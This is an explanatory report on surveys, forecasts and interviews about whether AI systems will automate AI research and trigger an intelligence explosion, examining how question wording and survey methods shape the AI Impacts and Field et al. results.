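# Will AI help build its successors? What surveys, forecasts and experiments say, and how the wording changes the answer

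## What it means for AI to help build its successors

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers and engineers devise training methods, write code, gather data, train models on large numbers of chips and test the results. AI systems now do some of this work, especially the coding. If their share keeps growing, AI progress could speed up, leaving people less time to understand each new system before the next one arrives. Researchers, forecasters and companies disagree widely about how much that share will grow and how soon.

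The earliest and latest dates are about ninety years apart. Of the 103 researchers who answered a Cybernews poll in October 2026, 26.2% said AI can already improve itself with little human involvement and 2.9% said it never will, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) pooled forecasts that AI researchers made in 2023 and found an even chance that by 2116 machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people.

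These are answers to different questions, because improving AI systems is one line of work, while "every occupation" also includes surgeons and shop assistants. Wording cannot explain the whole spread, since the Cybernews respondents were all asked the same question and still split between "already" and "never". But it explains enough that a date means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

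### Four claims

The claim that AI will help build its successors can mean only that AI systems do parts of the research under people's direction. It can also mean full automation, in which AI systems do every step, including choosing what to work on, without needing people. A third meaning is that AI's contribution, partial or complete, makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be. A fourth is that this speed-up compounds, because each improved system speeds up the work on the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less.

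Common terms blur the differences between these claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any use of AI's feedback to make better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the job fully autonomously. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree on whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. "Automation" is also ambiguous. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) count any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D as automated AI R&D, but speak of full automation only when AI systems drive the entire process.

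An ordinary experiment helps to keep the claims apart. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model will reason better if its training text contains more mathematics. She spends two days on the design: how large a test model to train, what to hold constant, which score will count as success. Changing the code that prepares the data, and getting it to work, takes four days. The computers then need three days to train one model on the old mixture and one on the new, while she watches for crashes. On the tenth day she compares the scores, decides whether the difference is more than chance, and decides whether the idea deserves a larger and much more expensive run. (These durations, and the other figures in the example, are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

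An AI coding system does the four days of programming in one, so the experiment takes seven days instead of ten. Researchers call this gain "uplift", meaning how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Her uplift is 4 on coding but only 10/7, or about 1.4, on the whole experiment. Even if the code appeared instantly, her uplift on the experiment would reach only 10/6, or about 1.7, because the other six days of work would remain. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. It is a good reason to check whether an uplift figure refers to one task or the whole job.

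Under full automation, the suspicion about mathematics doesn't have to come from a person. An AI system finds that the current model reasons badly, thinks of several remedies, picks this one, writes and runs the experiment, reads the scores and moves on to the next idea. Training still takes three days, so even if every other step took no time, one experiment would finish only a little over three times as fast. The laboratory could gain much more by running many experiments at once, if it had enough computers. A forecast of full automation therefore leaves open how much faster the research would go.

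The claim of faster progress is about the whole field, or at least a whole company. For example, a company that used to need twelve months to get from one generation of models to the next might now need six. Quicker experiments do not guarantee this, since the easy improvements may run out and each new one may take more experiments to find. Progress can also speed up without full automation. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may then be very rapid while people remain central to it.

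An intelligence explosion requires the model produced by these experiments to do the next round better and faster than its predecessor did. The intervals between generations might then be twelve months, six, three, one and a half, and so on, so that in theory an endless series of generations would fit into two years. With a single speed-up that does not compound, the intervals would be twelve, six, six and six months. If the speed-up fades, they might be twelve, six, eight and eleven. All three series start with twelve and six, and economic models of research are attempts to estimate which is most likely. Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns and long training runs among the frictions.

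Even the word "explosion" has more than one meaning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a definition in which the process, past a certain point, sustains itself and no longer requires human intervention. Chan and colleagues define it by pace alone. If a laboratory's progress became many times faster while people still chose its direction, it would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not the one given to the interviewees.

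Field and colleagues also loosened an existing definition of AI systems for AI R&D automation. The older definition required a system that could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company, while theirs requires one that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. They chose the broader wording to avoid leading the participants, which is reasonable for an interview. But a respondent could expect systems that meet the new definition very soon and systems that meet the older one decades from now, without contradicting herself.

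### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Most leading AI companies divide the steps in the example roughly between research engineers and research scientists. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it running, fix bugs, make it more efficient and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get the scarce computing time. Toner and colleagues, who make this distinction, add that the two roles overlap somewhat.

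Engineering and science are hardest to separate when judging results. Toner and colleagues take six categories of work from a small interview study: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They assign analysing results to engineers but interpreting a surprising result to scientists. Both assignments make sense. Calculating that the mathematics-heavy model scored two points higher is routine, but deciding that the difference comes from a flaw in the test, and that the whole line of work should stop, takes the kind of judgment that researchers often call taste. A statement that AI "can analyse experiments" could refer to either task.

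The same report divides the work into four levels, ordered roughly from what looks easiest to automate to what looks hardest: software and hardware engineering; conducting experiments; ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them; and strategy and leadership. As of January 2026, the report identified benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the first two levels and none for the last two. Full automation requires all four, so evidence about the last two may arrive only shortly before full automation does. Anyone who extrapolates from coding scores has to assume that AI will progress on the harder two levels as it has on the easier two. Much of the disagreement among experts is about that assumption.

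The ladder leaves out some of the work that AI companies do. A company that trains models also has to raise money, hire people and obtain hardware, and someone could call AI research fully automated while people still did all of that. Toner and colleagues count designing and manufacturing better chips as AI R&D in so far as it improves AI. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, where an improved system can go back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

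### Good's argument

The idea that machines could improve themselves in a chain goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (the proviso appears in an excerpt from a later book on Bookmate). The argument assumes full automation, since it starts from a machine that already outperforms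 everyone at every intellectual activity. It also assumes that the designers improve at least as fast as better designs become harder to find. Present-day forecasts are largely about those two assumptions.

### How an opinion becomes a number

There are two usual ways to ask the researcher in the example when she expects full automation of AI research. One is to fix the years and ask how likely it is within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other is to fix the probabilities and ask how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, she gives three points on a single rising curve, and if she were perfectly consistent, the form of the question would make no difference. But people rarely have such a curve in mind, and someone who sees "50 years" in the question may take that as a normal answer. Grace and colleagues guarded against this by giving half of their respondents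 one form and half the other.

A simple poll with boxes for "already", "within two years" and so on collects less information, because a respondent who thinks the event is 55% likely within two years ticks the same box as one who thinks it is 95% likely.

Many answers can be summarized by their median, which is the middle answer when all of them are put in order. If five people name 2028, 2030, 2035, 2060 and 2200 as their even-chance years, the median is 2035. The mean is about 2071, because the one very late answer raises it. Surveyors like the median because extreme answers affect it less, but it also hides how far apart the respondents are.

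Grace and colleagues instead got their dates by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times) to each respondent's three points, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not match any respondent's own estimate. If half the respondents are sure an event will happen within ten years and the other half are sure it will take at least a century, the averaged curve climbs to about 50% in the first decade and then stays flat for ninety years. A few extra optimists or pessimists would then shift the 50% year by most of a century. Likewise, an averaged 10% chance for next year can come from every respondent giving it about 10%, or from one in ten being certain and the rest giving it no chance.

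A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to an event on the assumption that something else has already happened. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked about an intelligence explosion on the assumption that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone can give a high answer and still think it unlikely that both events will happen. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance to full automation by 2035, and a 40% chance to an explosion soon afterwards if full automation does come by then, she gives only a 10% chance to the whole sequence.

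Forecast dates can also be conditional, and the effect is easier to miss. A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance that full automation ever arrives. If she is asked for the year by which it is as likely as not to have arrived, she will name the year by which she gives it a 50% chance. If the question tells her to assume that it will arrive, the same beliefs will lead her to name an earlier year, the one by which she gives it a 30% chance overall, because 30% is half of 60%.

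The choice of whom to ask also matters. Researchers who publish on AI know the technology well, but they are not experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues note of their own respondents. Employees of the leading companies see unreleased systems, but they also have a stake in the subject. Professional forecasters may have good records on other questions but little understanding of how research is done.

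The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, about 14%. A low response rate biases a result only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, as might happen if an invitation mentioned self-improving AI and mainly enthusiasts and worriers opened it. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by paying participants and giving few hints of the subject beforehand. Twenty-five interviews can bring out arguments that a questionnaire would miss, but percentages from such a small, hand-picked group are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

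### Feasible and adopted

Finally, a forecast may be about when something becomes possible or when people actually do it. Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. They also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when forecasting whole occupations.

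In the example, a system might become able to pick research questions as well as the researcher does. Her employer might still keep her in charge for years because the system costs too much to run, managers do not trust it with expensive experiments, or a regulator requires human approval. Toner and colleagues point out that capabilities precede adoption, so they treat benchmark results as an early signal of automation and records of use inside companies as a late one.

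A company can hand nearly all of its coding to AI systems and still depend on its staff to choose the experiments and catch the mistakes, so heavy use does not show that people have become dispensable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was describing adoption and assistance when he told the Los Angeles Times that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

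The 2116 forecast, by contrast, is about feasibility and covers every job. Slow adoption by cautious employers cannot explain why the forecast date is so late, unless the respondents disregarded the instruction.

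## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

The 2116 date comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. The survey asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will match people at various kinds of work, and what will follow. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts earlier, in 2012 and 2013, but AI Impacts has repeated almost the same questions each time, so its results can show whether opinion has changed. Only a few of those questions are about AI research itself, and the best-known dates come from the others.

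### Who answered, and how AI Impacts combined the answers

For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it wrote to about 4,271 of them and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies. Its *FAQ* on survey methods gives that year's response rate as 15%.

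AI Impacts ran the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The answers were by then more than eighteen months old, which is a long time in this field. The results here come from a press account, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

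No respondent answers the whole questionnaire. AI Impacts gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that it can ask about more subjects without making the survey longer. In 2023, for example, each person forecast four of 39 milestones, and each milestone received around 250 forecasts. Large random groups should hold much the same views, so if two of them get slightly different questions and give very different answers, the wording or setting of the questions must be responsible. But since different people answer the two questions, no respondent has to notice the conflict and resolve it.

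To combine the answers about dates, AI Impacts fits and averages gamma curves, as the previous section described. Tom Adamczewski, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgement. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it will usually pass near a respondent's three points and not exactly through them. It also climbs towards 100%, whatever the respondent believes. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every job has no way to express that, and the fitted curve will treat that 30% as a chance that they do so very late.

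### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks in two ways when machines will be able to do everything that people do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers". In both cases, respondents should ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

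The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. The gap was similar in the other rounds.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

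(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and some accounts still use that figure.)

According to Portfolio.hu, the forecast time left before HLMI has fallen from 45 years to 18 since 2016. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Nearly all of that shift came after the 2022 survey, and most of it came in the year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

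The gap between the two columns is harder to explain. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues therefore call the result surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it.

One possibility they offer is that people don't think of an occupation as the sum of its tasks. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, such as reading a scan, while "surgeon" may suggest emergencies, long training and responsibility for a patient's life. If so, the two groups of respondents were imagining different things, even though the definitions are nearly equivalent.

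The order of the questions may also matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when four occupations would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and forecast a date for that too. This reminded them of a job that is hard to automate just before they answered the FAOL question, and FAOL cannot come before that job is automatable. The HLMI group had no such reminder. AI Impacts could test this explanation fairly easily by asking some respondents about FAOL first.

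Only the HLMI group also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war or a long depression could delay automation, but respondents would have to think such a disaster very likely for this assumption alone to move the date by seventy years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats FAOL as the later date because it "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". But the FAOL and HLMI questions both asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

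Averaging is probably not the main cause of the gap, though it could produce a wide one, because a few extra pessimists can push the 50% year back by decades. The dates for a 10% chance also differ, with 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Counted from 2023, FAOL is three and a half times as far away as HLMI at the 10% mark (14 years against 4) and almost four times as far away at the 50% mark (93 years against 24). The FAOL group seem to have given later dates across the whole range.

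The 2116 figure also calls for caution because it relies partly on extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the last date they were asked about was usually around 2073. Their probabilities for later years were estimated from fitted curves. The figure is therefore better evidence that respondents thought FAOL was very far off than that they expected it in any particular decade.

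Both dates are for milestones more demanding than AI building its successors. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that "every task" is a very demanding standard, since it includes physical as well as intellectual work and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. Machines that met it could also do AI research. So if the HLMI forecast is right, AI research will be automatable by that date at the latest, and possibly much earlier if programming is easier to automate than physical work such as plumbing. A respondent could expect automated AI research in the 2030s and still answer 2047, or even 2116, to the AI Impacts questions.

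### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

Half of the respondents give years and the other half give probabilities, and each person uses the same form throughout the survey. In 2023, those who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. The answers from those who gave probabilities implied 34 years, or 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

The same thing happened in 2016 and 2022, so it is not an accident of one sample. The form of the question moved the date by 17 years, more than the widely reported 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023. Comparing the HLMI date with a forecast from another survey therefore requires knowing which form that survey used, because the form could account for a difference of this size.

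The trend over time is more reliable, because AI Impacts used both question forms in every round and the bias should largely cancel out. Even the longer of the 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also compared 2022 with 2023 using only respondents who had supplied the number of years themselves, and the fall was still statistically significant for both HLMI and FAOL.

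Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Assuming a steady pace, the median projection was that the area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This suggests that the FAOL date of 2116 is out of line with what researchers believe about the progress of their own work. It does not prove that the HLMI date is better, because reaching human level in speech recognition or robot control is not the same as doing every task.

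### The intelligence-explosion question

The most relevant item asks respondents to judge an argument about a feedback loop. The argument is that if AI carries out almost all R&D, better AI will make every technology advance faster, and AI is itself one of those technologies. Under this argument, the loop could make technological progress faster by "more than an order of magnitude" (more than ten times as fast) in less than five years. Respondents answer "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" by choosing one of five ranges. AI Impacts published the full set of answers for the first two rounds.

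| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The original report on the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives 26% for "quite unlikely" and 21% for "about even", a difference too small to matter. Both extreme answers became less common between the two rounds, with their combined share falling from 37% to 27%. The share who thought the argument more likely right than wrong (the top two ranges) rose only from 29% to 33%.

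In 2023, the median answer was again "about even chance"; Grace and colleagues leave the details to an appendix. Commentators often say that 53% of researchers that year thought the argument had at least an even chance of being right. This figure does not appear in the passage of the article that reports the question, but it is plausible, because a median of "about even chance" means that at least half of the respondents chose that answer or a higher one. The corresponding shares were 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022.

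The 53% figure does not mean that most AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion. In 2022, the 54% combined the third of respondents who clearly favoured the argument with the 21% who chose "about even chance". That range starts at 41%, so some of the 21% may have thought the argument slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Even respondents who favoured the argument were not forecasting the event, because the argument starts with "if". A respondent can accept it while believing that AI systems will never do nearly all research and development. The argument is also only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster. Someone who thinks this is possible, but that slow experiments or a shortage of chips will probably prevent it, might fairly tick "likely". Another respondent with the same expectations might tick "unlikely" because she takes "broadly correct" to mean that the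 speed-up will happen. We cannot tell from the answers which reading people had in mind.

The question is also about technology in general. A tenfold speed-up would have to reach medicine, energy and manufacturing, where progress depends on clinical trials and construction as well as ideas. A researcher could be confident that AI will soon make AI research ten times faster and still reject the argument as stated. So the 46% who answered "unlikely" or "quite unlikely" in 2022 may not have been sceptical about AI building its successors.

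In another question, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to give the probability that machine intelligence will make technology worldwide advance far faster than before, for example ten times as fast. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 20% for this happening within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. A companion question is about machines that are "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty years (50% in 2016).

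So the typical respondent thinks HLMI will probably transform the pace of technology eventually, but probably not at once. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion, but gave the possibility substantial weight. The 20% also applies only if HLMI arrives. Someone who gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, and a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of its arrival, would put the probability of the whole sequence at about 10%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures summarize different groups of people, but its result is far below the 53% in circulation, which comes from the same survey.

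### AI research as an occupation and as a set of tasks

Respondents consider four occupations before answering the FAOL question, and one of them is AI researcher. Of all the forecasts in the series, the one for AI researchers comes closest to full automation of AI research, but it has attracted much less attention than the dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues plot it on a chart of distant milestones and do not discuss the year in their text. They do report that it moved earlier between 2016 and the later surveys, while the dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople moved later. AI Impacts, in a post quoted by DailyAI, puts the change from 2022 to 2023 at about 25 years. That agrees with the chart, where the shift for AI researchers falls between the 13 years for HLMI and the 48 years for FAOL.

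The forecast moved by a quarter of a century in fourteen months, so it is not very firm. AI Impacts reports that, of the ordinary questions in the 2023 survey, respondents most often skipped the one asking how many years it would take for AI researchers to become automatable, perhaps because they were unsure themselves. Still, 90% of the people who saw the question answered it, so the skipping can't have distorted the result much. The forecast also comes from the FAOL part of the survey, where dates run late. If AI Impacts had asked when machines could do every task in AI research, without mentioning occupations, the answer might well have been decades earlier.

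Several of the 39 milestones are pieces of AI research. One is for an AI system to fine-tune an open-source language model without help, which means training an existing model whose workings are public to do a particular job better. The 2023 respondents thought there was at least an even chance that this would be feasible by 2028. Grace and colleagues reasonably class it as AI-driven AI progress, but it is a small example. In the experiment with the mathematics-heavy training text, a system with this ability could have done much of the work between the initial idea and the final decision. It would not have needed to suspect that more mathematics would help, or to decide whether the result justified a larger run.

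The respondents seem to have made a similar distinction. The chart of near-term milestones includes replicating a machine-learning paper as well as fine-tuning, while the chart of distant ones includes the occupation of AI researcher and a milestone labelled just "ML paper", which presumably means producing original work. In 2023, published researchers expected AI to carry out experiments soon and to take over the whole job much later. The same researchers can therefore look excited or dismissive, depending on whether someone quotes only the fine-tuning forecast or only the one for the occupation.

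### Criticisms and replies

A commenter on Grace's (2024) Effective Altruism Forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that the survey's 15% response rate left plenty of room for bias. The commenter argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI and may never have opened the survey.

Grace replies, in the AI Impacts document on methods, that most people who did not respond could not have known what the survey would ask, because the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. She also thinks the response rate is normal. She cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%.

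AI Impacts also looked up the people who had not replied. Women had responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia at about 84%. Respondents with an Asian undergraduate degree expected HLMI earlier than others, so a balanced sample would have produced a slightly earlier date. This check can detect demographic bias in who replied, but it can't detect differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same background.

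Much of Grace's defence concerns the survey's figures on human extinction, which drew the most heated criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For example, she shows that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else, which is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not create that result. They may still have affected the answers about HLMI dates or the explosion argument, because someone who has read a great deal about self-improving AI might well judge those questions differently.

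For questions about AI research, the choice of population may be a bigger problem than the response rate. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading AI companies have been publishing less. Portfolio.hu reports that the fourth survey describes researchers at those companies as probably under-represented for this reason. These researchers are the ones who can see how much of a leading laboratory's work AI systems already do. Their under-representation could make the dates too late if the other respondents lack inside knowledge, or it could reduce bias if working at such a company makes people overestimate its progress. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate forecasting project, typically expect much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do.

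Another objection is that knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting them. Grace largely agrees. She lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions among the survey's most serious weaknesses, and notes that individual answers vary so widely that most must be far wrong, although the group might still do better. She defends the survey on the grounds that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the stated guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good argument for running the survey but not for planning around 2047 in particular, and she herself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

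In response to concerns about wording, AI Impacts says that it discovered the problem by testing for it and has kept every version of the questions in later rounds so that readers can see the effect. That is more than most surveyors do. Still, a blend of 17 years and 34 years is only a compromise between two forms of a question, and the data don't show which form comes closer to what people really expect. The effect may be even larger for very small probabilities. In a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) that Grace discusses, people's estimates of the risk of extinction fell almost a millionfold after the surveyors gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of one in some number. Grace says that, as far as she knows, nobody has observed this more than once, and she doubts that it would apply to answers as high as 5% or 10%.

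The surveys give limited evidence of how accurate the respondents' forecasts are, because Grace and colleagues report how the milestone forecasts have changed rather than how they turned out. Of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts included in 2016, respondents in the later surveys put 15 at a later date than the original respondents had, and three at an earlier one. From 2022 to 2023 the forecasts moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 of 32 milestones moving earlier and 11 later. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 milestones on the list whether or not it thought AI had already reached them, so some of these forecasts may concern things that had already happened.

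Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI (machines that can do everything) came 14 years closer, while most of the milestones forecast in 2016 moved further away. If respondents were working out the HLMI date from the milestones that lead to it, the two should have moved in the same direction. The HLMI date more likely reflects a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

A fair test would compare each milestone's even-chance year with the year AI reached it. If the forecasters were well calibrated, AI would reach about half of the milestones by their even-chance years. In 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years, so a full check on that round must wait until 2033. The forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 can be checked much sooner, but if 2027 passes without HLMI, that will hardly count against the forecasters, who gave that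 outcome a 90% chance.

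## Interviews and a workshop with AI researchers

Interviews can give researchers more room than a questionnaire to explain why they disagree, sometimes by decades. Field and colleagues held their 25 interviews in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how dangerous the result would be.

The interviewers found seven of their 25 participants through papers that came up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from workshops on related subjects at two large machine-learning conferences in 2024. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants. The interviewers asked those earlier participants to recommend people who had thought hard about the subject or might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked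 at a leading AI company and four used to. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The searches could find only those sceptics who had thought the subject worth a paper. One doctoral student in the study doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

The interviews were hour-long conversations without set answer options, so the team had to work out each participant's position from the transcript. Severin Field alone read the transcripts for recurring themes, and the team did not measure whether a second reader would have found the same ones. To classify the positions shown in the paper's charts, the team gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, one anonymized transcript at a time. In the paper's sample prompt, which concerns whether companies would release models capable of AI research, the team told Claude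 to copy out the relevant passages, choose "internal", "public", "uncertain" or "no clear position", and note whether the participant stated the view or only implied it.

The paper's abstract and body give different results for that question. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the body, only 20 participants gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Even if all six count as expecting internal use, the total is 16. That is only one short of the abstract's figure, but the gap between 17 and the ten who expected internal use without qualification is large enough to matter.

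### A definition that existing tools could meet

The interviews were about "AI systems for AI R&D automation", or ASARA, a term from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Field and colleagues loosened the definition so that a system only has to contribute meaningfully to AI R&D, rather than replace research staff.

The stricter definition requires AI that could take over the whole job of the researcher who wants to try more mathematics in the training text, while the looser one may already cover the coding system that saves her three days. According to Toner and colleagues, technical staff at the leading companies were spending a large part of their time with AI tools by mid-2025, so a participant using the looser definition could fairly have answered that ASARA already existed.

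Eth and Davidson's argument for an explosion depends on the strict sense of ASARA, in which AI systems can do every research task. They reason that it will then be possible to run far more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones. A tool that only helps with research still needs a person for the rest of the work, so the supply of people limits how much it can do. Someone can therefore agree that ASARA in the loose sense is coming without accepting the argument for an explosion.

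The order of the questions probably led participants to think of the dramatic version again. Before asking about risk, the interviewers brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems progress within one year from directed research tasks to improving themselves faster than people can follow. They summarized it for anyone who had not read it, then asked whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion. When they went on to ask about worries over ASARA, many participants must have been thinking of something much more powerful than a coding assistant.

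### Worried and doubtful at once

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI systems first get better at programming under close human supervision, then take over parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally run complete research cycles. One company researcher thought the first stage would achieve most of the progress needed, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

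Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most were worried about broad effects rather than one particular disaster. In 18 interviews, participants worried that faster AI progress would make every other danger worse, and in 17, that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six participants raised the concern that whoever automated research first could gain a permanent lead.

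Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated research among the gravest risks, but 16 of the 25 expressed scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 people therefore held both views, so the figure of 20 is not a count of people who expect an explosion. The two views are consistent, because a person can worry about an unlikely event whose consequences would be very bad, or can think that research going three times faster would be dangerous enough.

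Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power, a constraint that economic models of research cover in detail, and five mentioned limited data. Some thought AI systems must reach a minimum level of ability before improvement can sustain itself. One company researcher's test was whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models could not do until fairly recently. Sceptics thought a system would only refine its existing design without a fundamental breakthrough. Another company researcher objected to the idea that somebody will one day get self-improvement working, and thought the change would be gradual and had already begun.

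Little of this doubt appeared in the press. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) called the study a survey and reported that all but two of the 25 experts "said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion". Field and colleagues had written that all but two were comfortable discussing an explosion, "or at least speculating" about one, as if it were the natural consequence of automation. The other two disliked the term. Semafor's sentence is defensible because "could" means only that an explosion is possible. But readers who hear about those 23 people and not the 16 will think the group was much more convinced than it was.

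Field's own later account, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), also goes a little further than the paper. Field writes that the interviewees do not disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, but in the paper two participants clearly dismissed it.

### Ideas and execution

Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Many described the missing ability as creativity or taste. Two thought validation was the real difficulty, because AI systems can produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. For example, a model could easily list fifty ways to improve weak reasoning, such as adding more mathematics to the training text, but a laboratory has to choose the few it has the resources to test on a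 large scale.

A doctoral student explained why AI systems may find that choice hard to learn. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the exceptional idea in advance. Field adds that it is difficult to train a model on promising hypotheses because nobody can write an answer key for them without hindsight. Despite these doubts about paradigm-shifting ideas, the same student apparently expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years.

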